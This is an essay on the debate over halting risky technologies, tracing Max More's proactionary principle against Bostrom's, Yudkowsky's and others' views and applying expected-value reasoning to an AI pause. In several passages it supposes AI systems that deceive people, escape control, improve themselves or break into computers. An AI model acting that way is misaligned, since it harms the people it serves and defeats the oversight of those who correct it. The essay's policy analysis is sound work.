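One of Bostrom's examples challenges More's preference for proven threats. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people have to act on what they know. More's ranking would have put this hypothetical danger below a war that was killing people every day. The physicists sensibly did the calculations before testing the bomb.

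But a reassuring calculation may be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis has a serious flaw, and a flawed analysis would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the official estimate. Bostrom made this point in 2013, and it is a good reason to distrust very small numbers about poorly understood technologies. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a hidden flaw in a safety analysis, even for a familiar and simple technology.

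Fuller replied to Bostrom from the proactionary side in a 2015 article for the think tank IEET. He called Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary" because it treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. He thought a disaster that kills a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that kills everybody, and that survivors could use the upheaval to pursue ideals they could not have achieved in normal times. People do adapt to terrible events, but that does not address a disaster that nobody survives. Fuller also observed that none of the Cold War's worst cases came about, but anyone alive to write about human extinction would see that it had not happened, however likely it had been.

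### Keeping a way back

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who wrote for the website WorldChanging, disliked both the precautionary and proactionary principles and proposed a third in March 2006. A blog post, *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), quotes it at length. He wanted decisions about promising but uncertain technologies to have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". For example, he thought modified crops should be designed so that people could remove them from the environment if problems appeared. Like More, he would count the benefits people lose by holding back. He would also consider unintended uses and how a technology might interact with existing systems.

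More's discount treats the feasibility of adaptation as given, whereas Cascio wants designers to improve it in advance. Suppose a crop has a 2% chance of doing $3 billion of damage to wild plants, an expected loss of $60 million. If a $10 million design change would let farmers remove the crop in time to prevent four-fifths of that damage, it would save an expected $48 million. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) made a similar proposal the same year. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he wanted them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes.

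Cascio himself doubted whether people can always reverse a technology or predict its effects, and he offered his principle as a heuristic. The blog post adds that companies may refuse to withdraw a profitable product. This is a serious objection, since being able to remove a crop doesn't help if nobody is willing to do it. The post's claim that armies have never abandoned a weapons technology because of the risks is too strong. As Joy had pointed out, the United States gave up biological weapons.

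Cascio's principle is also hard to reconcile with his earlier advice. The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) connected the principle with the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome on the internet. Nobody can withdraw a genome once other people have copied it, so a strong bias towards reversibility would favour holding it back. But in *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) had argued against Joy that researchers should share their knowledge of dangerous technologies widely, so that millions of people could look for flaws and build defences. Sharing knowledge this widely may be the right policy, but it is one of the hardest to reverse.

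### Precaution only against ruin

Cascio's bias would apply to a wide range of technologies. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, proposed a much stricter rule for very few technologies. They would invoke precaution only if harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because people can estimate the risk from past data and a miscalculation has limited consequences. They would weigh the heart drug's risks and benefits much as More would. They even regarded the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

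Where ruin is possible, they require near-certainty that an activity is safe, and they put the burden of proof on the people who propose it. One of their arguments is that a person who accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. After 10,000 such chances, the probability of ruin is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. The probability rises this way only if people keep taking risks of a similar size.

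Taleb and colleagues also measure harm by adding up destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit. But nobody can show that banning a technology has exactly no chance of contributing to extinction, so the ban has an infinite expected harm too, and the calculation can't help anyone choose. Sunstein had made the same complaint about strong precaution. Taleb and colleagues say that people can treat some risks as practically zero, which is sensible, but then a non-zero probability is no longer enough to decide the question. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives is easier to work with because it is enormous but finite, so people can still compare one small chance of extinction with another.

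Taleb and his colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops because they saw a risk of global harm. Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, summarised their fear as a sequence in which modified genes make a crop so desirable that the whole world plants it, a new disease destroys it, and humanity starves. The group objected that this ignores biological constraints. If the group is right, the crops belong in the same category as the heart drug, and officials should count the life years lost while Golden Rice awaited approval. But no finite number of those losses would justify taking the risk if Taleb and his colleagues are right.

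### When a halt is also dangerous

More's defenders can find support in his text. He asked for restrictions in proportion to the probable effects, and 8 million expected deaths would justify very severe ones. He also gave irreversible effects priority over transient ones. In a published lecture, More (2006) said that the principle is biased against neither innovation nor caution, and that there are better and worse ways of going ahead with a technology. An official who reads "significant probability" with this in mind could restrict something that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, but More's wording also lets a less careful official ignore that risk.

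His better defence is that a halt may also risk extinction. In the same lecture he warned that comfortable people can't assume they will stay comfortable, because new threats constantly arise from nature and other people. Bostrom agreed that stopping is dangerous. He defined existential disasters to include a permanent end to technological progress, and he thought humanity had no chance of avoiding such disasters without technology.

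Suppose a technology carries a one-time 0.1% risk of extinction, but would protect people from other dangers that together carry a 0.05% risk per decade. A ban that lasts more than about twenty years is more dangerous than the technology. A ten-year halt makes sense if researchers use it to cut the technology's own risk to 0.02%, because the total risk is then about 0.07%. If they cut it only to 0.08%, the total is about 0.13%, and the halt has made extinction more likely. Yudkowsky's demand for survival "at all costs" doesn't help with this choice, since there is a chance of extinction either way.

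The defence depends heavily on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity within a century. Most of the 0.05% would therefore have to come from human activity, such as engineering germs, and a new technology might make those dangers worse. For this reason, Bostrom favoured speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development.

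## What early AI risk thinkers kept and what they rejected

Bostrom published his case for differential technological development in 2002, two years before More drafted the proactionary principle. Without these dates, a reader might easily assume that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did much of the early work on the dangers of AI, got their views from More, because they can sound a lot like him when they write about bans.

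Someone who says that More's stance shaped early thinking about AI risk could mean any of three things:

- Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared his premise that halting a technology costs lives.
- His principle influenced them.
- They accepted its rule for AI, so that developers may go ahead unless somebody else makes the case for a restriction.

People can share a premise without having borrowed it from each other, and they can accept it without accepting More's rule.

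### The quarrel with Joy came first

The extropians began arguing about relinquishment as soon as Joy's essay appeared. On 13 March 2000, when few of them had read it, a member of their mailing list tried to work out where they would disagree with Joy. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the member wrote that extropians would not support a world of mindless grey goo, or one where a biotechnology mistake killed everybody, but they accepted that people might change enormously and even stop being biological. Some, like the roboticist Hans Moravec, thought it would be fine if machines replaced humanity, as children replace their parents. Opposing bans therefore didn't commit an extropian to any particular view about AI, or even to thinking that human extinction would be bad.

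The message *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) says the list had already raked Joy "over the coals" by June. Its author was disappointed that most of the 85 readers whose replies *Wired* printed favoured Joy. One of them, the novelist Vernor Vinge, thought relinquishing a technology was probably a bad idea if the people enforcing the ban would have to keep it.

In a message to the list on 17 February 2001, *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's "remedies" were unworkable. He joked that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run around in circles, while the Men in Black would ask to see the aliens' passports.

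More's principle can't have influenced any of this, because he hadn't written it yet. More himself might have, since his reply to Joy was a year old by then and he had founded the institute that gave the list its name. But Kurzweil and other people on the list had made many of the same points in the same year as that reply, so it's hard to say how much More influenced Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's case against a ban in 2001

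Four months later, Yudkowsky (2001) gave his reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out a plan for building an AI that would help people and not harm them, even after it had improved itself far beyond human intelligence. In a chapter on policy, he put minus signs next to regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign next to "selective support", which meant choosing a technology and trying to speed it up.

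Yudkowsky was already using Bostrom's concept of existential risk, and he worried that people who met such a risk would panic and run into a bigger one. A plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction has about an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.9) of ending in extinction. He thought people might still prefer it to a plan with a 20% risk of extinction, because it offers some hope of complete safety.

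Yudkowsky thought relinquishing AI was a hopeless plan. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity could agree not to develop AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI research, faster computers would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He challenged anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing to get rid of the world's nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

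His most original argument also relied on faster computers. He expected them to make AI easier to build, because brute force can make up for a lack of insight, but not easier to keep friendly, since that depends on understanding. If a ban slowed AI research while chips kept improving, the people who finally built an AI could be less skilled than those who would have built it without the ban, and no better at making it safe.

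This is a good objection to a ban on AI research that doesn't also restrict chips, but it doesn't show that extra time is useless. Understanding takes years to acquire, and theorists could spend those years on safety while nobody was allowed to build AI. Yudkowsky saw little need for extra time because he thought safety would take little work. He predicted that even in a hurried project, friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful team wouldn't fall far behind a reckless one.

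He also opposed regulation because he expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, such as unbreakable laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he thought would fail. He doubted that a court could check what mattered. An inspector can see whether a self-replicating machine encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Institute recommended, but not whether programmers have been honest with themselves about an AI's goals. He wanted researchers to put informal pressure on each other instead.

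Much of this resembles More's 2000 essay, but Yudkowsky's chapter has no counterpart to More's argument about the dying. Yudkowsky does not mention patients who would lose a cure while AI research was halted. He also granted that relinquishment was "at least vaguely plausible" for cloning and modified crops if the aim was only to keep them rare. More wanted those technologies to flourish, so he would not have been happy with that concession.

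### Bostrom's alternative to a general halt

Bostrom had talked to both sides. In *Existential Risks* he thanks Joy for discussions, and he cites a draft of Yudkowsky's book when he describes how a badly programmed superintelligence might kill everyone.

Bostrom agreed that a ban can't be completely enforced if the technology promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories. But he thought the harm from violations depends on the technology. A few illegal factories making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, so an imperfect ban may be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that can copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

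People might still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, and differential technological development is an attempt to do this. For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries or groups could attack.

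He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. It had its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face those "at some point no matter what". A superintelligence could advise on policy and help build defences against nanobots, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might think is a safer route to superintelligence.

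Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20% risk that falls to 5% if a friendly superintelligence is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 76% (0.8 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does.

The comparison depends on the assumption that AI gets no safer with time. If researchers used the wait to cut its risk from 20% to 5%, the two orders would be equally good. If they cut it any further, AI should come second. Bostrom's paper gives no estimate of how much researchers could reduce the risk by waiting, so his case for early superintelligence is incomplete.

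In 2002, Bostrom and More would both have opposed a halt to AI research, but Bostrom didn't rely on a presumption in favour of innovators. He wrote in a note that the "core wisdom" of the precautionary principle is that people must act on their best present estimate of a risk. He thought stronger readings, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, could easily become "unreasonably simplistic". His criticism of those readings applies equally to a principle that puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

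He came close to reversing More's presumption for nanotechnology. Once a laboratory had built a general-purpose assembler, he wanted countries to limit its uses temporarily, monitor everybody who had one and, as a last resort, attack any country that refused to join. He would treat a country's decision to go ahead without enough regulation as an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. He suggested compensating its people for the attack, since most would have done nothing wrong.

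### How much a delay costs

Bostrom took the harm of delay at least as seriously as More did. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he tried to estimate how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle other star systems.

He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Spread over a century, that is more than 10^13 lives for every second of delay. His larger estimate assumes that advanced computers could run human minds. If the computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and running one mind takes 10^17, the supercluster could hold 10^38 lives per century, or roughly 10^29 per second.

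Bostrom argued against developing technology as fast as possible, even though these figures seem to support it. If a one-second delay loses ten trillion lives, slow regulation does more harm than More claimed. But Bostrom reasoned that humanity would never settle space if it went extinct first.

Suppose a successful civilisation could use the stars for T years and would gain the same amount each year. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of the total. If the delay also raises the chance of success by Δ, to a new level p, it breaks even when

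d = T × Δ / p

Bostrom didn't write out this formula, but it leads to his conclusion that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so T can be set at one billion years. If Δ is one percentage point, d is at least ten million years, because p can't be more than 1.

Max More wanted officials to count everything that is lost through delay. Nick Bostrom counted it on a much larger scale than More attempted, and found that it hardly mattered compared with the risk of extinction. On his figures, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances of survival by only about one in a billion, and a halt that made extinction one in a billion more likely would be a mistake however short it was. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether a halt makes survival more or less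 likely.

Bostrom was writing mainly for utilitarians who think it is good to create more happy people. Others think people have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, he wrote, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss roughly comparable to those from world poverty and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive would live long enough to enjoy the enormous benefits of settling space, perhaps because medicine learned to reverse ageing. Anyone who cares only about existing people should therefore care about speed as well as safety, since those who die of old age before the technology arrives will miss those benefits.

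The two views differ greatly in how much delay they would accept for safety. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom put the world's death rate at 150,000 people a day, which is about 55 million a year, or 0.9% of six billion. If a new technology would save everyone alive when it arrives, a utilitarian who counts only existing people should accept a one-year delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.9 percentage points. That is some nine million times the reduction required by a utilitarian who also counts future people.

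The extropians tended to count only existing people, which makes a long halt very hard to justify. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include most people now alive, even a smooth transition that took another eighty years would be a major existential risk. He didn't try to settle whether only existing people should count.

### Yudkowsky after 2004

More published the principle in 2004, so it could have influenced Yudkowsky's later writing. Yudkowsky had read it, but when he replied to More's draft in November 2005, he rejected applying the principle to dangers that could kill everyone.

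Yudkowsky was also giving up some of his earlier ideas. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message he copied to the extropians in June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) said that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he called "a legitimate example of what not to do". He was writing about how to design a friendly AI, not about bans, but his 2001 policy had depended partly on the belief that friendliness would take little extra effort to add, and that belief was now in doubt.

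Yudkowsky still opposed a halt. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter already in draft by then, he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate (Yudkowsky 2008). Speeding up a technology is a local strategy, because one group with enough money can do it. Slowing one down needs a majority, and winning a majority takes decades of work that usually fails. Halting one tends to need everyone, so a single defector can ruin it. He advised people to ask how far they could realistically speed up or slow down a technology, rather than whether to develop it. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, with more attention to politics.

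More's principle has no similar classification. More asked whether a restriction would do more good than harm, while Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could bring it about. A halt might be well worth having even if nobody could achieve it.

Later in 2008, Yudkowsky described the origins of his attitude to technology in *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He recalls that his father used to say today's regulators would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up thinking of scientists and engineers as the good guys and people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines as the bad guys. He doesn't mention More. He may have left him out, but he already had this attitude at nine, long before More's 2004 principle.

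Yudkowsky still thought that delay kills people. Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with him, had brought up slow drug approval in the United States, and a reader had responded by citing thalidomide, which harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only 17 in America. Yudkowsky replied with an estimate that the American approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. But as another reader later objected, the estimate seems to leave out everyone spared by useless or dangerous products never reaching the market because their makers know they would be rejected. That number could be large, and it is hard to measure because the products never appear.

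The essay is more critical of what he did with this belief. In about 1997 or 1998, he heard other enthusiasts say that defending against molecular nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he first realized that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Until then, he had thought that the future might kill individual people but could never itself be lost.

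He had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible, and after this discovery he kept the plan but now wanted to beat nanotechnology. By 2008 he regarded this as a serious mistake, because he had found a new reason for his old plan instead of reconsidering it. That is a good reason to be wary of the 2001 case for selective support. The argument about nanotechnology might still be sound, but it was not what first convinced him to build AI quickly.

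### Would they have opposed a halt that worked?

If Bostrom and Yudkowsky opposed a halt only because they thought nobody could enforce it, they had less in common with More than they seem to. More had told Joy both that relinquishment would fail and that people would die waiting. Someone who accepts only the first objection should support a halt if enforcement becomes possible.

Bostrom fits this description fairly well. He objected to bans that some people could evade, and he was willing to use force to prevent evasion when the danger was great enough. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce, though he wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities in return. *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a slight improvement in humanity's chances would outweigh the deaths during an effective halt. But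 he had another reason to want AI soon, which was that it could help against other dangers, and an enforceable ban on AI alone would have deprived humanity of that help. He would have found it harder to reject an enforceable halt to both AI and nanotechnology.

The difficulty of enforcement explains less of Yudkowsky's position in 2001. He called relinquishment implausible "to the point of impossibility", and he gave that objection more space than any other. But he would also have opposed enforceable rules, because he expected officials to enforce the wrong ones. Like More, he disliked giving people power over others because they claimed to have a bright idea. He also expected a friendly AI to handle humanity's other problems, so a ban that worked would have prevented what he most wanted to build.

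Other writers on AI risk also came to rely on the practical objection to relinquishment. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) surveyed proposals for dealing with AI as capable as people and rejected relinquishment as unviable, partly because nobody had ever permanently given up such a broadly useful technology. Citations in works this late, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* from the same year, can't show that More's principle shaped the positions Bostrom and Yudkowsky took between 2001 and 2003.

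An objection about enforcement also depends on facts that can change. Yudkowsky's lone hacker is a serious problem if a powerful AI can run on an ordinary computer, but a much smaller one if it needs machines that only a few organisations can afford. Yudkowsky now calls for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. That would be a strange position for someone who had accepted More's rule, but it is easier to reach for someone who thought Joy was right about the danger but not the remedy.

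## The principle applied to a halt in AI development

Unlike Yudkowsky, Max More did not come to support a ban on AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published an open letter proposing a pause. It asked all AI laboratories to go at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the aim as giving safety research "a bit more time to catch up". More than a thousand people had signed the letter when he wrote, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

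Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He wanted to shut the work down altogether and thought the problem might take decades to solve.

### More against the six-month pause

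More answered that spring with an article called "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". Cannon (2023), who shares most of Yudkowsky's fears, summarises it at some length in *AI Apocalypse*. More called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures "even worse". He had given Joy several of his reasons 23 years earlier. He expected China and Russia to ignore a pause and perhaps use it to get ahead, and he thought a pause would slow medical research, including work on extending life.

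He also pointed out that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have always been wrong, so anyone who predicts another should have strong evidence. This resembles the reference-class forecasting he recommended in 2013, but the result depends on which cases count as similar. Superintelligent AI looks fairly harmless compared with failed prophecies, but much less so compared with what happened to other animals when humans arrived.

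A newer argument against a pause was that it would create what AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, developers can make one big jump when the pause ends instead of several small ones, which people can learn from more safely. Yudkowsky had worried about something similar in 2001. The overhang argument is weak against this pause, because chips don't improve much in six months.

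More doubted that a superintelligent AI would harm people. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. That gives an AI a reason to trade with people, but not if it can take what they have more easily than it can buy it. More fell back on the argument that there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so none of them could take over. This would help people only if at least some of those AIs wanted or needed to protect them.

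More did want some limits. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, asked for a reasonable degree of transparency, and favoured special-purpose AI over general AI. The last preference puts him closer to Yudkowsky than his tone suggests, since Yudkowsky most wants to stop general AI, but More did not propose to forbid it.

### Eight conditions for a catastrophe

By June 2023 More had published another essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", in which he tried to show how much would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied on 23 June and listed the conditions More had used. The AI would have to

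- have real intelligence
- be "agentic", meaning that it pursues goals by its own actions
- be able to act in the world
- be uncontrollable
- be unique
- have an alien morality
- improve itself
- deceive people

More took these from Rohit Krishnan's essay *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Krishnan modelled his nine-factor equation on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors.

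If all eight conditions are necessary and each has an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of a catastrophe is

0.5^8 ≈ 0.4%

If each has a 90% chance, it is

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

Under this method, somebody who knows nothing about any of the conditions and puts each at 50% out of modesty would end up more than 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe.

The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. An AI that deceives people and improves itself is harder to control than one that does neither. If two conditions each have a 50% chance but the second always holds when the first does, the chance of both is 50%, not the 25% that multiplying them would give. Anyone multiplying the probabilities should therefore estimate each one assuming the earlier conditions hold, which usually gives higher figures.

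Wood's main objection was that disaster could happen in several ways. People might misconfigure an AI or hack it, its design might have flaws, it might meet an environment its makers hadn't expected, or it might interact badly with other AIs. The last case requires more than one AI, so being unique can't be a necessary condition for every catastrophe. Nor can having an alien morality, because an AI hacked by terrorists could cause a catastrophe without one.

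Wood concluded that people should add probabilities instead of multiplying them. Strictly, they should multiply the probabilities of the conditions along each route and then combine the routes. Ten independent routes with a 0.4% chance each give a total of about 4%. Adding slightly overstates the total when more than one disaster can strike (four independent routes at 5% each come to 18.5%, not 20%), but this hardly affects Wood's point.

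More replied in a comment on 26 June. He admitted that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and had ended up avoiding it, presenting his own list of obstacles to an AI disaster. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

This concession was fair, but it doesn't go far enough. Human extinction is an outcome that could come about in more than one way, so the probabilities add up there too. Even a 0.4% chance of extinction would mean about 31 million expected deaths, and More's threshold of "significant probability" could exclude a risk of that size.

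### Liability without a Department of AI

Wood also accused More of offering only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. More denied this with some irritation. He wrote that he had never wanted the benefits of AI "as quickly as possible without any safety measures", and that several measures in his essay would slow development. A presumption in favour of innovation still allowed for caution.

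The chief measure More cited was legal responsibility. Courts would hold the makers and users of AI accountable under existing liability law, including product recalls, and under property and contract law, clarified where necessary. Insurance and other compensation schemes would cover accidents. More pointed out that if he had wanted speed regardless of the consequences, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability.

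These measures suit an AI that gives bad medical advice or crashes a car, because the victims or their families can sue. They do very little about extinction, which leaves nobody to sue and nobody to pay. A government could make developers pay for the risk in advance, but the price would be enormous. For a system with a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people, at only $1 million a life, the fair premium is

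0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion

No company could pay it. If officials believed the 0.1% figure, compulsory insurance would work as a ban. They could leave extinction out of the policy, but then developers would have no financial reason to prevent it.

More opposed a central Department of AI, which he called the first thing most people think of. He argued that such agencies nearly always block innovations until somebody proves them safe, and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example. He cited the economist Gordon Tullock on agencies' incentives and warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. Both problems are real, but they need different remedies, because an agency that is too strict should be less so, while a captured one may already be far too lenient with the largest companies.

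Wood's third point was that trial and error is acceptable for local harm, but that a different approach is needed where the result could be global "ruin", much as Taleb and his colleagues had proposed. More replied that it's easy to say regulation could be better, but that agencies' incentives make it bad in practice. That is a reason to distrust a particular agency, but it doesn't answer the part of Wood's point about ruin.

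### Putting brakes on the singularity

In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", published on 22 June 2025, More next questioned whether AI would bring a singularity, a sudden and overwhelming change driven by machines far more intelligent than people. He expected a "surge" instead. Companies took a long time to reorganise around electricity and personal computers, and he thought old business models, conflicting regulations and public distrust would slow AI in the same way. He also doubted that an AI as capable as a human would quickly lead to a superintelligent one. He argued that faster processing would not be enough without a better understanding of intelligence.

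A sequel followed in August. One reader commented that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, the opposite of what an approaching singularity should produce. Someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and no sign yet that AI had changed this, but added that many believers expect a break in the trend, and past productivity figures can't rule one out.

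If More is right, a halt is less necessary, because people would have time to notice problems and correct them. But it would also do less harm if current systems are unlikely to solve ageing in the near future, as More suggested to Giulio Prisco in *A conversation with Max More*.

Practical obstacles may also slow AI's benefits more than its dangers. A company with a new treatment for ageing has to run trials, satisfy regulators and persuade patients, but an AI trying to break into computers or deceive its users would face none of these delays.

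### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More and Yudkowsky argued online about halting AI development with Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who studies long-term risks. All four had been on the extropians' mailing list. *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), the invitation to the event, presented Yudkowsky's call for a global halt alongside More's "progress guided by informed risk-taking".

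The organisers released an edited recording later that month. It is a better guide to what the speakers said than either of two written accounts, though the accounts agree on the main positions. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a reporter who places himself "unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp", and *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary.

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence as a "black box", an AI system whose builders can't see how it works, will kill everyone. When More asked whether the problem was specific to current language models, Yudkowsky replied that any black-box method would produce much the same result. He said developers would need a very different technology, one whose workings they understood, for there to be a chance of things going well.

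More replied that everyone is already dying of ageing, and AI might prevent it. He also thought a government could stop AI development only by taking so much control that it would become an existential threat to freedom. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question*, he found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He couldn't see why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He thought they might settle for good enough results or make trade-offs.

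Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", will treat you much as an AI with only one would. This is a persuasive argument that complicated goals aren't automatically kind, but it's less persuasive about why none of the thousand would be friendly, which is the part More doubted.

More also argued that language models were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. Such claims go out of date quickly, and he and Prisco had already agreed that AI was helping with mathematical demonstrations. More's argument also covers only language models, while Yudkowsky's applies to any AI that is a black box.

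Sandberg took a middle position. He doubted that anyone could prove a complicated AI perfectly safe, but thought several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. He conceded that such defences eventually fail. He took treaties more seriously than More did, because even dull bureaucratic agreements shape how governments behave, but he warned that AI will become harder to monitor as it needs less computing power.

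Vita-More asked what would happen if somebody broke an agreement to halt AI development. Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China ban AI, North Korea builds it anyway, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Mindplex reports that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. He wants an eventual way out of the ban, and had some hope for making humans more intelligent, since many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way.

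He said the panel had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". More's own procedure offers a way to test that.

### How much a year's delay costs

About 60 million people now die each year, or 0.75% of eight billion. If AI would end all those deaths, a one-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to break even, slightly less than the 0.9 points that follow from Bostrom's death rate for 2002. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore justify the halt, but lowering it only to 9.5% would not.

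The calculation depends on several generous assumptions. It assumes that AI is certain to end all deaths, including those from accidents and wars, as soon as it arrives. If AI ended only deaths from ageing, perhaps 40 million a year, the break-even figure would fall to 0.5 percentage points. If it had a one in ten chance of ending all 60 million deaths a year, the figure would fall to 0.075 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that a one-year halt delays AI by exactly a year, that the halt does no other good or harm, and that only people now alive count.

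Wood has challenged the assumption about ageing. He argues that a lack of more capable AI isn't holding the research back, and that experiments on middle-aged mice have a good chance of extending their healthy lives. He works part-time for a foundation that runs such experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But if he is right, funders could save many of the 60 million during a halt, and the halt would do much less harm than More fears.

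A longer halt has to cut the risk by more. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could slow it down until the world was ready. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would last ten years and would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points on the same assumptions.

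### One halt, two verdicts

Suppose governments are considering a one-year international halt to training more powerful AI, and their officials assess it using the same procedure applied to the heart drug.

Under More's assumptions, the halt does badly at almost every step. He thinks the danger is small and the predictions are weak, and he can offer milder measures, such as liability. He also expects change to be gradual enough for people to adapt, and some countries to cheat. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, the danger is close to certain, people could not adapt because they would be dead, liability is useless, and a treaty backed by force can make other countries comply. He would mainly object that a year is too short.

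Neither man has given a full set of figures, so the ones below are invented to match what they have said.

| | More | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction if there is no halt | 2% | 95% |
| Share of that danger people could avert by adapting | 50% | 0% |
| Share of the remaining danger a one-year halt removes | 5% | 10% |
| Cut in the risk of extinction | 0.05 points | 9.5 points |

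The halt needs a cut of 0.75 points, so it fails with More's figures and passes easily with Yudkowsky's.

Whether the halt passes depends on the choice between Yudkowsky's 95% and More's 2%. If More accepts only the 95%, the cut becomes about 2.4 points and the halt passes. If he keeps his 2% but accepts both of Yudkowsky's other figures, the cut is only 0.2 points and the halt still fails. Yudkowsky would have to oppose the halt if he accepted More's 2%, but he could accept More's view of either adaptation or how well a halt works and still support it.

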